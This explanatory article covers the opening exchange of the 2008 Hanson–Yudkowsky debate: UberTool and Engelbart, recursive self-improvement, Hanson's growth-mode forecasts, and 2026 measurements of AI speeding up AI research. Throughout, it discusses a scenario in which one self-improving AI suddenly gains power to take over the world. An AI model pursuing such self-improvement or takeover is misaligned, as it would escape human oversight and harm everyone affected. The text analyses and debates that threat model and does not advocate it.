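# The opening exchange of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff, November 2008

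## The two debaters, the nine posts and the question in dispute

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was an exchange of blog posts in late 2008 about how sudden the arrival of powerful artificial intelligence might be, and how much of the world the first such system might come to control. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote most of it on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up or stop it. Hanson thought this very unlikely. Both used "foom" to mean a very fast rise of one AI system from modest ability to overwhelming power, driven by self-improvement. "Hard takeoff" means the same thing.

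The standard text of the exchange is Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book that collects the posts, the two men's comments on them, guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, and a transcript of their live debate in 2011.

### The people and the blog

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to *Robin Hanson*, Reason magazine's contributor note. He then earned a doctorate in social science from Caltech in 1997 and joined the economics department at George Mason University in August 1999. He was still teaching there at the time of the debate in 2008.

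Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published the book. The institute first planned to build advanced AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky changed course in 2001, when he concluded that making such an AI safe might be a problem in its own right. He called the goal "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose final aims and actual behavior are good for people, however powerful it becomes.

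Overcoming Bias was then a group blog, and Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of its posts, according to the *Overcoming Bias* page on LessWrong, the site to which Yudkowsky and others moved in 2009. So they already knew each other's writing well. Both also held that honest reasoners who know of each other's opinions should not go on disagreeing, and Yudkowsky remarked on 20 November that they were nonetheless doing so. He took this as a sign that their real differences lay in intuitions neither had managed to put into words. That helps explain why the opening exchange is mostly about how to think about the future of AI, rather than about AI itself.

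### What foom would involve

Later in the debate, Hanson's *Stuck In Throat* summarized Yudkowsky's position and included a timescale. In this scenario, a stupid AI starts to make itself smarter, but for a long while the process is slow and the outside world hardly notices. Then it speeds up, and the AI probably goes from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week. It can outpace the society around it because it can change its basic mental architecture, while humans cannot change theirs.

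The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one. Yudkowsky illustrated it in a comment with a wheelbarrow. If a laborer pushes the wheelbarrow at constant speed, the graph of distance against time is a straight line. If its speed is instead proportional to the distance *x* it has already covered, then *dx/dt = kx*, where *k* is a constant, and the graph is an exponential curve. Evolution built human brains, and human brains do science, but science has so far done little to redesign the brain. An AI that redesigned itself would be changing the same system that does the redesigning.

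Exponential growth alone does not amount to a foom, because it can be slow. A quantity *x* that grows exponentially at rate *k* doubles every (ln 2)/*k* units of time, and a small *k* gives the kind of growth that people know from savings accounts. Yudkowsky expected more from an AI that fed its ideas back into its own design. He thought its growth curve would be flat below some threshold and explosive above it. He apologized for the haste of this comment and promised a fuller account. Hanson wanted to know what would raise the growth rate in such a system, since economists who study growth had spent decades on that question.

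### Outside view and inside view

Much of the dispute over method concerns two ways of forecasting, which Hanson took from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. An inside view is a forecast based on the details and causes of the case at hand, such as the plan, the obstacles and the likely course of events. An outside view ignores those details and is based on how a chosen set of similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out.

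The best-known evidence for the outside view comes from the planning fallacy, people's habit of expecting their projects to go as planned. Yudkowsky had described the research on the blog the year before the debate, in *Planning Fallacy*. The psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. The students told the researchers that they had usually finished such work one day before the deadline, so they could have made an accurate forecast from memory but did not.

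More detail can make a forecast worse. Buehler and colleagues asked one group to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and this group expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who simply named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Describing the plan in detail made people more confident but no more accurate, and it is fair to worry that any detailed story of how an AI takes over the world could do the same.

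Yudkowsky had recommended the outside view in print, but for projects broadly similar to a reference class of earlier ones, such as a student's next essay. He and Hanson disagreed about whether anything in history is as similar to self-improving AI as a student's earlier essays are to the next one.

### From June to November 2008

Hanson was the first to raise the question, in *Outside View of Singularity* on 20 June 2008. He complained that nearly everything people wrote about a coming "singularity" (here, a sudden jump to a much faster rate of growth) took an inside view, and that errors pile up quickly in such reasoning. He instead took as his reference class the few great accelerations of the past, such as farming and industry, and concluded that the next one would favor its pioneers only moderately, with "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He also predicted that people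 would answer with reasons why this case was an exception, and asked readers to keep "a wary open mind".

Yudkowsky answered the next day with "The Outside View's Domain", and on 23 June with a longer post that he called a down payment on his views, since he was busy with other things. When the two discussed the matter at a conference in Oxford, Hanson suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates. Yudkowsky later wrote that this had never occurred to him. The argument resumed on 12 November, when Hanson published the first of four posts, a puzzle about a business plan.

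| Date (2008) | Author | Post | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Hanson | "Fund UberTool?" | What would convince an investor that a firm could improve its own tools in private until it dominated most industries? |
| 13 November | Hanson | "Engelbart as UberTool?" | The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this; what odds did his team deserve? |
| 15 November | Hanson | "Friendly Teams" | Engelbart's team displaced almost nobody, so why expect more of a small team of AIs? |
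| 16 November | Hanson | "Friendliness Factors" | Fifteen factors affect how far the winner of a competition pulls ahead of the rest. |
| 18 November | Yudkowsky | "The Weak Inside View" | For an event without precedent, loose reasoning about causes beats extending a trend. |
| 18 November | Hanson | "Setting the Stage" | The two agree on a good deal and differ most over a sudden takeover by one AI. |
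| 19 November | Yudkowsky | "The First World Takeover" | The first molecule to copy itself broke with every earlier trend in the universe. |
| 19 November | Hanson | "Abstraction, Not Analogy" | All forecasting relies on abstractions, and the economics of growth offers well-tried ones. |
| 20 November | Yudkowsky | "Whence Your Abstractions?" | Putting farming, industry and AI in one category comes close to assuming the conclusion. |

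The 2013 book groups these nine posts as its "Prologue" and calls the forty-odd that follow the "Main Sequence". Others start the debate at a different point. When LessWrong's readers reran it at a post a day, they began with "Abstraction, Not Analogy", and *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* supplied some of the earlier material as preparation. In a passage that *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* reproduces, Hanson dated the whole debate from June to December 2008.

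The book wrongly dates "AI Go Foom", the post that opens the Main Sequence, to 10 November. In this post, Hanson tries to state Yudkowsky's argument for him. He begins by quoting the closing challenge of "Setting the Stage", from 18 November, and notes that it had drawn no response, so the post appeared on 18 November at the earliest. The book places it before "Emulations Go Foom", which LessWrong's rerun of that post dates to 22 November. This gives only a rough upper limit, because the book's order is not strictly chronological (a post from June comes between the two). The printed date could be a slip for 19 or 20 November.

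### Where they agreed and where they parted

"Setting the Stage" is the most useful of the nine posts for seeing what was in dispute, because Hanson lists the points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. In his view, both thought that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that it already deserved attention. Both thought it more likely than not to arrive within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. Both thought long historical trends were suggestive, but not strongly so, and that mathematics and deep insight can do better than trend-fitting and crude analogy. Hanson also agreed that some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence friendly, and he was not urging Yudkowsky to change jobs.

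They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

The second figure is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view, and Yudkowsky neither accepts nor corrects it in his reply, as the book prints it. It is also only a lower bound. In a comment on "The Weak Inside View", Hanson described Yudkowsky as finding it *likely* that hand-coded AI would come within a few decades, and likely that it would come as one machine suddenly able to take over the world, which sounds like a good deal more than 10%.

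Hanson's own figure of below 1% covers only the sudden, unannounced rise of a single hand-coded AI. It excludes a world in which thousands of competing AIs gradually pushed humans aside, so it is not an estimate of the total danger from AI. Hanson's doubt about hand-coding also explains little of the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave hand-coding a one-in-three chance of arriving first, and that only the first kind of AI to arrive could make such a leap. An overall chance below 1% would then mean a chance below 3% even if hand-coding did arrive first, so most of his confidence must have come from something else.

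Hanson wrote that he preferred to apply standard methods to unusual topics, and that he relied here on concepts from the study of economic growth, which many researchers had tried out on many events. Yudkowsky, he said, relied on concepts of his own, which few others had adopted or tested. Hanson concluded that it was up to Yudkowsky to show how those concepts implied a sudden takeover.

Yudkowsky replied that this gave him too much credit. The idea of an "intelligence explosion" came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a still better one. Yudkowsky added that many AI researchers believed something similar and that he was "hardly its inventor". His reply answers a charge of eccentricity, but Hanson's complaint was about testing, and the idea's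 age doesn't show that anyone had tested it. Hanson answered that he had not meant that Yudkowsky invented hard takeoff. He considered earlier accounts of it "pretty hand-wavy" by the standards of growth economics, and he wanted to see the best available version so that he could criticize it.

### Which kind of AI would come first

Hanson and Yudkowsky also had what Hanson called a modest disagreement about how machine intelligence would first be achieved, and later events have tested both men's forecasts. They considered two routes feasible. One was hand-coding, in which programmers write a mind directly, using a few big insights and many small ones. The other was whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Yudkowsky expected hand-coding to succeed first.

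Hanson thought emulation would probably arrive before hand-coded AI. He took the slow progress of hand-coding at face value and accepted the opinion of most veteran AI researchers that success was many decades away. Reasonable projections of existing trends suggested that emulation would take about two to six decades, so it would arrive roughly between 2028 and 2068.

The AI of 2026 was built by neither route. Its developers train a large neural network by automatically adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts human writing well, then train it further by rewarding good answers and finished tasks. People write the training program, but they don't have to write out the network's knowledge and skills line by line or scan a brain.

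Yudkowsky was closer to right about which would come first, since software that copies no particular brain became capable before brain emulation did. Hanson was right to distrust hand-coding, though he was wrong about what would overtake it. His "less than 1%" referred to a hand-coded AI, so read literally it does not apply to a trained network. The two men's arguments about whether one system would leap ahead of all the others depend much less on how programmers build it.

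## Could one team improve its own tools until it dominated the economy?

Hanson began the debate with "Fund UberTool?", which described a company whose tools help to improve one another. He asked what would convince an investor that the company could get far ahead of everyone else. Over the next few days, he asked Yudkowsky why anyone should worry about a small team of self-improving AIs if such a company was implausible.

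### The UberTool plan

The post, reprinted as the first chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, starts from the way people use tools to make other tools. One type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Chip-design software aids computer chips, and faster chips aid the software because it runs on them. A loop like this can include more than two tools. If the loop is short and each tool helps the next a great deal, the whole set may improve unusually fast. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms end quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially.

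UberTool Corp thinks it has found the tools for another storm. It plans to spend millions of dollars on them, selling a few minor patents along the way but keeping the main improvements for its own toolmakers to use in making further ones. It will work in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of success could justify investing. If success were worth $10 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of it would be worth $10 million. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

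UberTool's plan depends on secrecy. A firm that sells its better tools as it invents them may get rich, but its customers improve too, and some of them are toolmakers. UberTool pulls far ahead only if its private improvements come faster than those the world's other toolmakers make by learning from one another.

Yudkowsky first answered, in a comment, that UberTool would need an invention of the same order as animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming set too low a standard. If an investor could say without exaggeration that the invention looked much larger than farming, he saw no reason to expect it to have a smaller effect. He would also have distrusted founders who talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in an UberTool would hardly think in those terms. He did not explain how an investor could tell in advance whether an invention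 was large enough, which is what Hanson had asked.

### Engelbart's team

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 published "Augmenting Human Intellect", a report on using computers to make people better at solving hard problems. Engelbart wanted a whole way of working that combined hunches and trial and error with better concepts, better notation and powerful machines, rather than "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations" (quoted in Nielsen 2015). Computer tools would also help his team build better computer tools, so Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone he knew to carrying out an UberTool plan.

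In 1968 Engelbart's team showed its work to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration included the first public showing of a computer mouse, along with interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text that later became the basis of the web. Hanson asked what odds of "taking over the world" an observer should have given this team, although Engelbart never suggested that it might.

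By Hanson's account, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a clearer vision would have made much difference, even if Engelbart could have traveled forward in time to see a modern computer. In "Friendly Teams" he argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of people who make and use such tools. A small team cannot supply them by itself, however good its big ideas are. Hanson could think of small teams that had suddenly gained great power, but none that had done so through rapidly improving tools.

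One team is weak evidence for such a general claim. Engelbart never tried to keep his tools secret until he could dominate other industries, and his team lost its funding in the early 1970s, which makes it a poor test of how far its tools could have taken it. But the loss of funding doesn't fully explain the outcome, because the team had both the money and the tools for some years before that and did not race ahead.

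### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky admitted that he first reacted to the comparison with "What on Earth? With a *mouse*?" He took it more seriously after reading the opening parts of the 1962 report, and on 26 November he answered it in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He agreed with Hanson that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool, but they disagreed about why, and so about what the failure implied for AI.

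Yudkowsky thought that computers helped only with the visible part of thinking. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting is easier than retyping. But suppose he overestimated tenfold how much of the labor of writing comes from using a typewriter. A tool that he expected to make writers 20% more productive would then make them only 2% more productive, because word processors don't help the parts of the brain that search for good sentences and arguments. The same holds for the creative work of inventing better computers, which has to improve for the process to be self-reinforcing.

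Yudkowsky described the feedback with a number, *k*, borrowed from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. Suppose an improvement of size *g* leads to another of size *kg*, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the gains add up to *g* + *kg* + *k*²*g* + … = *g*/(1 − *k*), and growth levels off. In one of his examples, a program that speeds up other programs makes itself 20% faster and uses the extra speed to find a little more to improve. The total speedup goes from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never passes 25%. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

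For a team like UberTool's, Yudkowsky imagined a 50% gain that led to a further 10% and then a further 1%. Together these make the team about 67% more productive (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67), and it stays at that level. If the world outside has a thousand times as many brains, the team does less than 0.2% as much work as everyone else. Most of the technology it uses also comes from outside. If a team makes 1% of the progress it relies on and becomes 50% better at making it, its total progress speeds up by 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought such a small advantage would easily get lost in the noise.

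Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape these limits because the tool would itself be a mind. It could improve the hidden part of thinking and take over work that UberTool has to leave to thousands or millions of engineers elsewhere. As it did more of that work itself, its own improvements would speed up a larger share of its progress. In an earlier post, he had asked readers to imagine a mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point with each click.

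In "Total Nano Domination", published the next day, Yudkowsky extended the argument from labor to supplies. Engelbart depended on other firms for chips and electricity, so he could not improve them himself. Yudkowsky doubted that Engelbart would have succeeded even with his own chips and power, because computers helped too little in making better computers. But a group that could also manufacture everything it needed would not have this limit. Yudkowsky imagined computer models of human researchers running at 10,000 times human speed, in a world where machines could quickly build anything from atoms. For those researchers, a lead of 50 minutes would be worth almost a year of work. He did not expect this future, but he used it to argue that races become less stable as each competitor brings more of its supply chain in-house.

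Hanson had already challenged Yudkowsky's guess that a computer gave its user an advantage of about 10%. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the noncomputer tools of the 1950s, even "at the task of creating better computer tools". He also asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive, when so many past inventions had made further inventions easier.

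Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the gain in intelligence, and that only gains people could reinvest in even better tools mattered here. This answer covers office work but not the second half of Hanson's question. Computers had clearly been a great help in making computers, since nobody could lay out a modern chip with pencil and paper. Yudkowsky's stronger point was that the whole industry shared this benefit, so it put no single firm ahead.

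Hanson still wanted to know why a self-improving AI would be so much more autonomous than a team of people improving their own tools. In his argument, Yudkowsky described what would happen once an AI could do nearly all the work of AI research. He said less about the period before that, when the AI would do half the work and people, suppliers and competitors would do the rest.

### How far a winner pulls ahead

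Even a strong loop of improvement leads to a takeover only if rivals fail to keep up. In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone, and listed factors that would make the best product much better than the others. Yudkowsky objected to the title because a mind far stronger than any other might still be friendly in his sense of the word. After Hanson reworded the passage, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and proposed more. The table gives the main factors.

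| Factor | Proposed by | Effect on the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative advantage | Hanson | Widens it: earlier wins bring resources that help to win again. |
| Grabbing first | Hanson | Widens it, if a valuable resource is cheap to seize and defend. |
| Lumpy design | Hanson | Widens it: quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. |
| Number of competitors | Hanson | Brings first and second closer, but takes the first further from the average. |
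| Interdependence | Hanson | Narrows it: firms that buy from one another share in the winner's gains. |
| Information leaks and shared standards | Hanson | Narrow it: rivals can copy the leader, and similar designs make copying easier. |
| Structure variance | Yudkowsky | Widens it: competitors with very different designs perform differently. |
| Recursivity | Yudkowsky | Widens it: a competitor's output quickly becomes an input to its own next step. |
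| Shared values and smooth payoffs | Yudkowsky | Narrow it: rivals share more if they want similar things and no single prize decides the race. |

The entry on the number of competitors depends on an assumption about how quality is distributed. Extra competitors bring the best two closer together if quality follows a bell curve, but they can widen the gap at the top if quality has a long tail, with a few results far exceeding the rest. Lumpy design can produce such a tail, but Hanson's reading of Engelbart implies that tools are not very lumpy.

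Yudkowsky wrote that he focused mostly on structure variance, recursivity and the self-improvement implied in cumulative advantage, and that these explained why human brains had taken over while Engelbart had not. Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to his list, but was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see that AIs had more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

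### How much AI speeds up AI research

Several companies now use AI to build better AI, so researchers can measure a feedback loop that Hanson and Yudkowsky could only imagine. Much of the published evidence concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its software, according to Tom's Hardware. In an internal test, Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. The speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

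An eightfold gain in code speeds up research by much less than eightfold. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated the effect with a standard formula from economics. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. Eight times the code then makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labor has a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, and computing power does not change, research goes 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Kwa's central estimate of the gain in researchers' productivity was lower than 2.8, at about 2.5, because AI may write longer code than people do, or code that nobody much needs. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions.

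The drop from eight to less than two resembles Yudkowsky's example of a writer who gets a better typewriter but still has most of the work to do. It also fits Hanson's view that a finished product takes far more than a powerful tool.

The most direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times the old rate on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the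 current acceleration.

The doubling is a rough estimate. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%. Still, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change. If the estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic has got much more out of its tools than Engelbart's team did.

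For AI to double the overall rate of progress, it must speed up researchers' labor by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated a factor of about ten, with wide uncertainty. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, the labor speedup must be the square of the methods speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes the figure higher.

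Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, close to the tenfold estimate, but self-reports are weak evidence. Kwa notes that programmers in an earlier METR study thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave a median speedup of four times, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a true fourfold speedup very unlikely. The tenfold estimate therefore rests mainly on Cotra's model, and different weights for labor and compute would change it a good deal.

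None of this is yet a foom. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky in the debate describing a rise that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Anthropic has made roughly two years of progress, at its old rate, in one year. A single doubling also cannot show whether *k* is above or below 1, because a process can double its pace once and then either level off or run away. For a foom, the pace would have to keep rising without a matching rise in computing power. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But by Cotra's argument about harder ideas, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

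### Whether one laboratory is pulling ahead

So far the loop does not seem to have left one company alone at the front. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has said that it would slow down or pause only if rival laboratories at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a halt by one company would merely change who leads. A firm with the lead described in the UberTool scenario could stop for a while and still be ahead. But this is only a company's statement about its own position, and it does not specify how far apart the laboratories are.

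Hanson's factors suggest why rivals might stay close. The leading companies all train large neural networks, so they can use one another's ideas. They rely on other firms to make their chips. They also sell access to their models while they build the next ones, whereas UberTool would have kept its tools to itself. Anthropic evidently worries about leaks, since it told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

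Companies whose public models look equally good could still have unreleased models of very different strength. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that the companies have stronger models they have not released, and that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer when its internal models are included. In this respect the companies resemble UberTool, since their own researchers work with the best tools before anyone else can buy them.

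Such a lead matters more when progress is faster. At twice the old rate, a company six months ahead of its rivals has a lead that used to take a year of work. If AI sped up research a hundredfold, the same six months would equal fifty years of work at the old rate, and copying the leader's last published model would do little to help rivals catch up.

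## What past jumps in economic growth suggest about the next one

Based on the record of past growth, Hanson thought the whole world economy might, within a century, start to double every few weeks. But he doubted that one team could leave everyone else behind, and he used the same record to argue that the pioneers of the next era would not keep most of its gains for themselves.

### Three eras and their doubling times

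The model comes from Hanson's 1998 working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in May 2000. He divided history into a few growth modes, long eras in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady interval. His data were 54 estimates of world output since two million B.C. For nearly all of that time nobody measured output, so the economist Brad De Long had inferred it from population. Most people used to live near subsistence, so twice as many people meant about twice as much output. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with two newer population estimates.

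Hanson first added four exponential curves together. They fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, but one had a doubling time of 58 years and matched no era that historians recognize. It seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry. He therefore tried three curves and let each transition between eras have its own speed. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* the output of the new one, total output is *(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)*. When *a* = 1, this is the sum of the two. A larger *a* makes the transition sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it more gradual.

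This version, which Hanson preferred, had an average error of 1.7%. The best-fitting hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever faster and reaches infinity on a definite date, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The table gives the preferred fit. Its first row tracks the size of the largest animal brains, which Hanson included as the growth that came before human growth.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speedup over previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
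|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million B.C. | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million B.C. | about 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | about 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | A.D. 2020 | about 140-fold | more than 9.2 |

The last row gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy has never doubled that fast. When Hanson wrote, it took about 15 years. He attributed the difference to a very gradual transition from farming to industry (*a* is only 0.094, against 2.4 for the start of farming), which he thought the world was still in the middle of.

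Hanson also refitted his models to the data up to 1900 and used them to forecast the twentieth century. His preferred version predicted that output would grow 22-fold, or about 3.1% a year, but it grew 37-fold, or about 3.7% a year. The four-curve version, which Hanson liked less, came much closer, predicting 35-fold growth. In the preferred version, the refitted doubling time of 6.4 years was almost the same as before, but the midpoint of the transition moved from 2020 to 2060. Both versions gave respectable forecasts of how an era already under way would continue, but these forecasts don't test the claim that another era will follow.

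### From years to weeks

Hanson forecast the next era by assuming its speedup would be about as large as one of the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speedups in the table gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

Someone using the same method in 1700, knowing only the first two speedups, would have forecast a doubling time of about four to six years for the era after farming. That is close to the fitted 6.3 years but much shorter than the 15 years the economy actually reached.

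In June 2008 Hanson presented the idea to engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with slightly different numbers. He wrote that past transitions had sped up growth between 60-fold and 250-fold, that the economy now doubled in about 15 years, and that after another such transition it would double in "a week to a month". But his figures imply a doubling time of about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

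Hanson did not explain the difference. He most likely took the range from the earlier paper, since 6.3 years divided by the same two factors gives roughly one to six weeks. The article's dates also suggest this. Hanson counted ten doublings in the industrial era so far and suggested that the next transition would come around 2075 if the era lasted for 16 doublings, as brain growth had. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until about 2098, so he must have expected growth to speed up. But the factor of 60 is 900 years divided by 15, so the article seems to mix two versions of the model.

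The choice of model affects the forecast far more than this slip does. In the four-curve version, the same method gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. That version fits the data almost as well and did better on the twentieth-century test. So the forecast of weeks rather than years depends on Hanson's judgment that the 58-year curve was not a real era.

The dates are even less precise. The next transition was due in 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066, 2072 or 2162, depending on the model and on which past era is used to estimate the length of the present one. Hanson took this to mean the world was perhaps overdue for a transition.

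He expected the change to be abrupt once it began. In his worked example, the new mode raises the economy's growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. In a later passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he allowed more time for the transition, roughly a decade, which he thought was long enough for ordinary software testing to reveal whether AI systems were going wrong.

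Hanson looked for a cause of the next jump that would affect the whole economy at once. Manufacturing made up less than 10% of American output, so even vastly better factories would not be enough. Wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a substitute for human labor was the obvious candidate. If machines could do most mental work as well as people, firms could build workers faster than families can raise them, and those workers would get cheaper as computers did. Growth could take off even if the machines were no smarter than people and never got smarter.

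### What the pioneers gained

We can't tell from this who would own the new economy. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson argued that pioneers had gained less from each transition than from the one before, and suggested three reasons.

One factor is the number of generations that fit into a doubling time. If pioneers keep their lead for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, the fewer generations a doubling takes, the less time their descendants have to crowd out everyone else's. At 25 years to a generation, a doubling took about 9,000 generations among hunters, 36 among farmers and less than one in the industrial economy.

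Hanson's other two reasons concern information and trade. Groups that can learn from one another can copy a better way of life, which otherwise spreads only when those who have it displace those who don't. Groups that depend on one another through trade also find it harder to push one another aside. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal on the rest of the world. Several items in "Friendliness Factors" restate these points for competing firms.

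Hanson conceded that the first reason depends on generation times, and it may well reverse for AI. If a program can be copied in minutes, a doubling time of a month would again contain thousands of generations. He considered the trends toward shared information and interdependence more robust. But a reader pointed out in a comment on the post that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server.

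Hanson's argument also depends heavily on his assumption that rivals catch up faster as the economy speeds up. Rivals might still need twelve weeks to copy an invention, because people have to notice it, hire staff and sign contracts. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, the pioneer could grow 64-fold in that time. Hanson gave no measure of the pioneers' gains in any of the transitions, so he offered a plausible ordering of four very different events but no trend to extrapolate.

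Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about this in 2011. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion at their live debate was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did.

### How far Hanson trusted the series

Yudkowsky objected that a trend may not survive a change in its causes, and asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth jumps stopped. Hanson replied, in a comment that he and Yudkowsky reprint, that he put the probability of its "not continuing roughly as it has" at about 1/4 to 1/2. He described that as one or two bits of surprise, where two bits is the surprise of tossing two heads in a row.

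Hanson made this large concession even though he put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single hand-coded AI below 1%. If his trend has a one-in-four chance of breaking, the chance of such a takeover after a break must be below 4% to keep the total below 1%. If the chance of a break is one in two, the limit is 2%. Hanson must therefore have thought a takeover very unlikely even if his trend broke, so the trend cannot be what made him so confident.

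There is good reason to be wary of the forecast, because it uses three speedups and the first compares brains with an economy. Hanson answered in the Spectrum article that only a fool would confidently expect every pattern to continue, but that it was also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". That is a fair defense of taking a fast new era seriously, but it doesn't justify an estimate to the nearest week.

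The data are weak too. The hunting era lasted nearly two million years, but Hanson had only two population estimates for all of it before 10,000 B.C. For the start of the farming era, De Long had used the same population figures as the economist Michael Kremer. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 B.C. to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel was criticizing Kremer's theory that growth rates rise in proportion to the size of the economy, but the finding weakens Hanson's estimates for the farming era just as much. Garfinkel called Hanson's three exponentials the "neatest alternative" to Kremer's theory, but thought it more likely that growth in each earlier era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate.

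### Smooth acceleration as a rival

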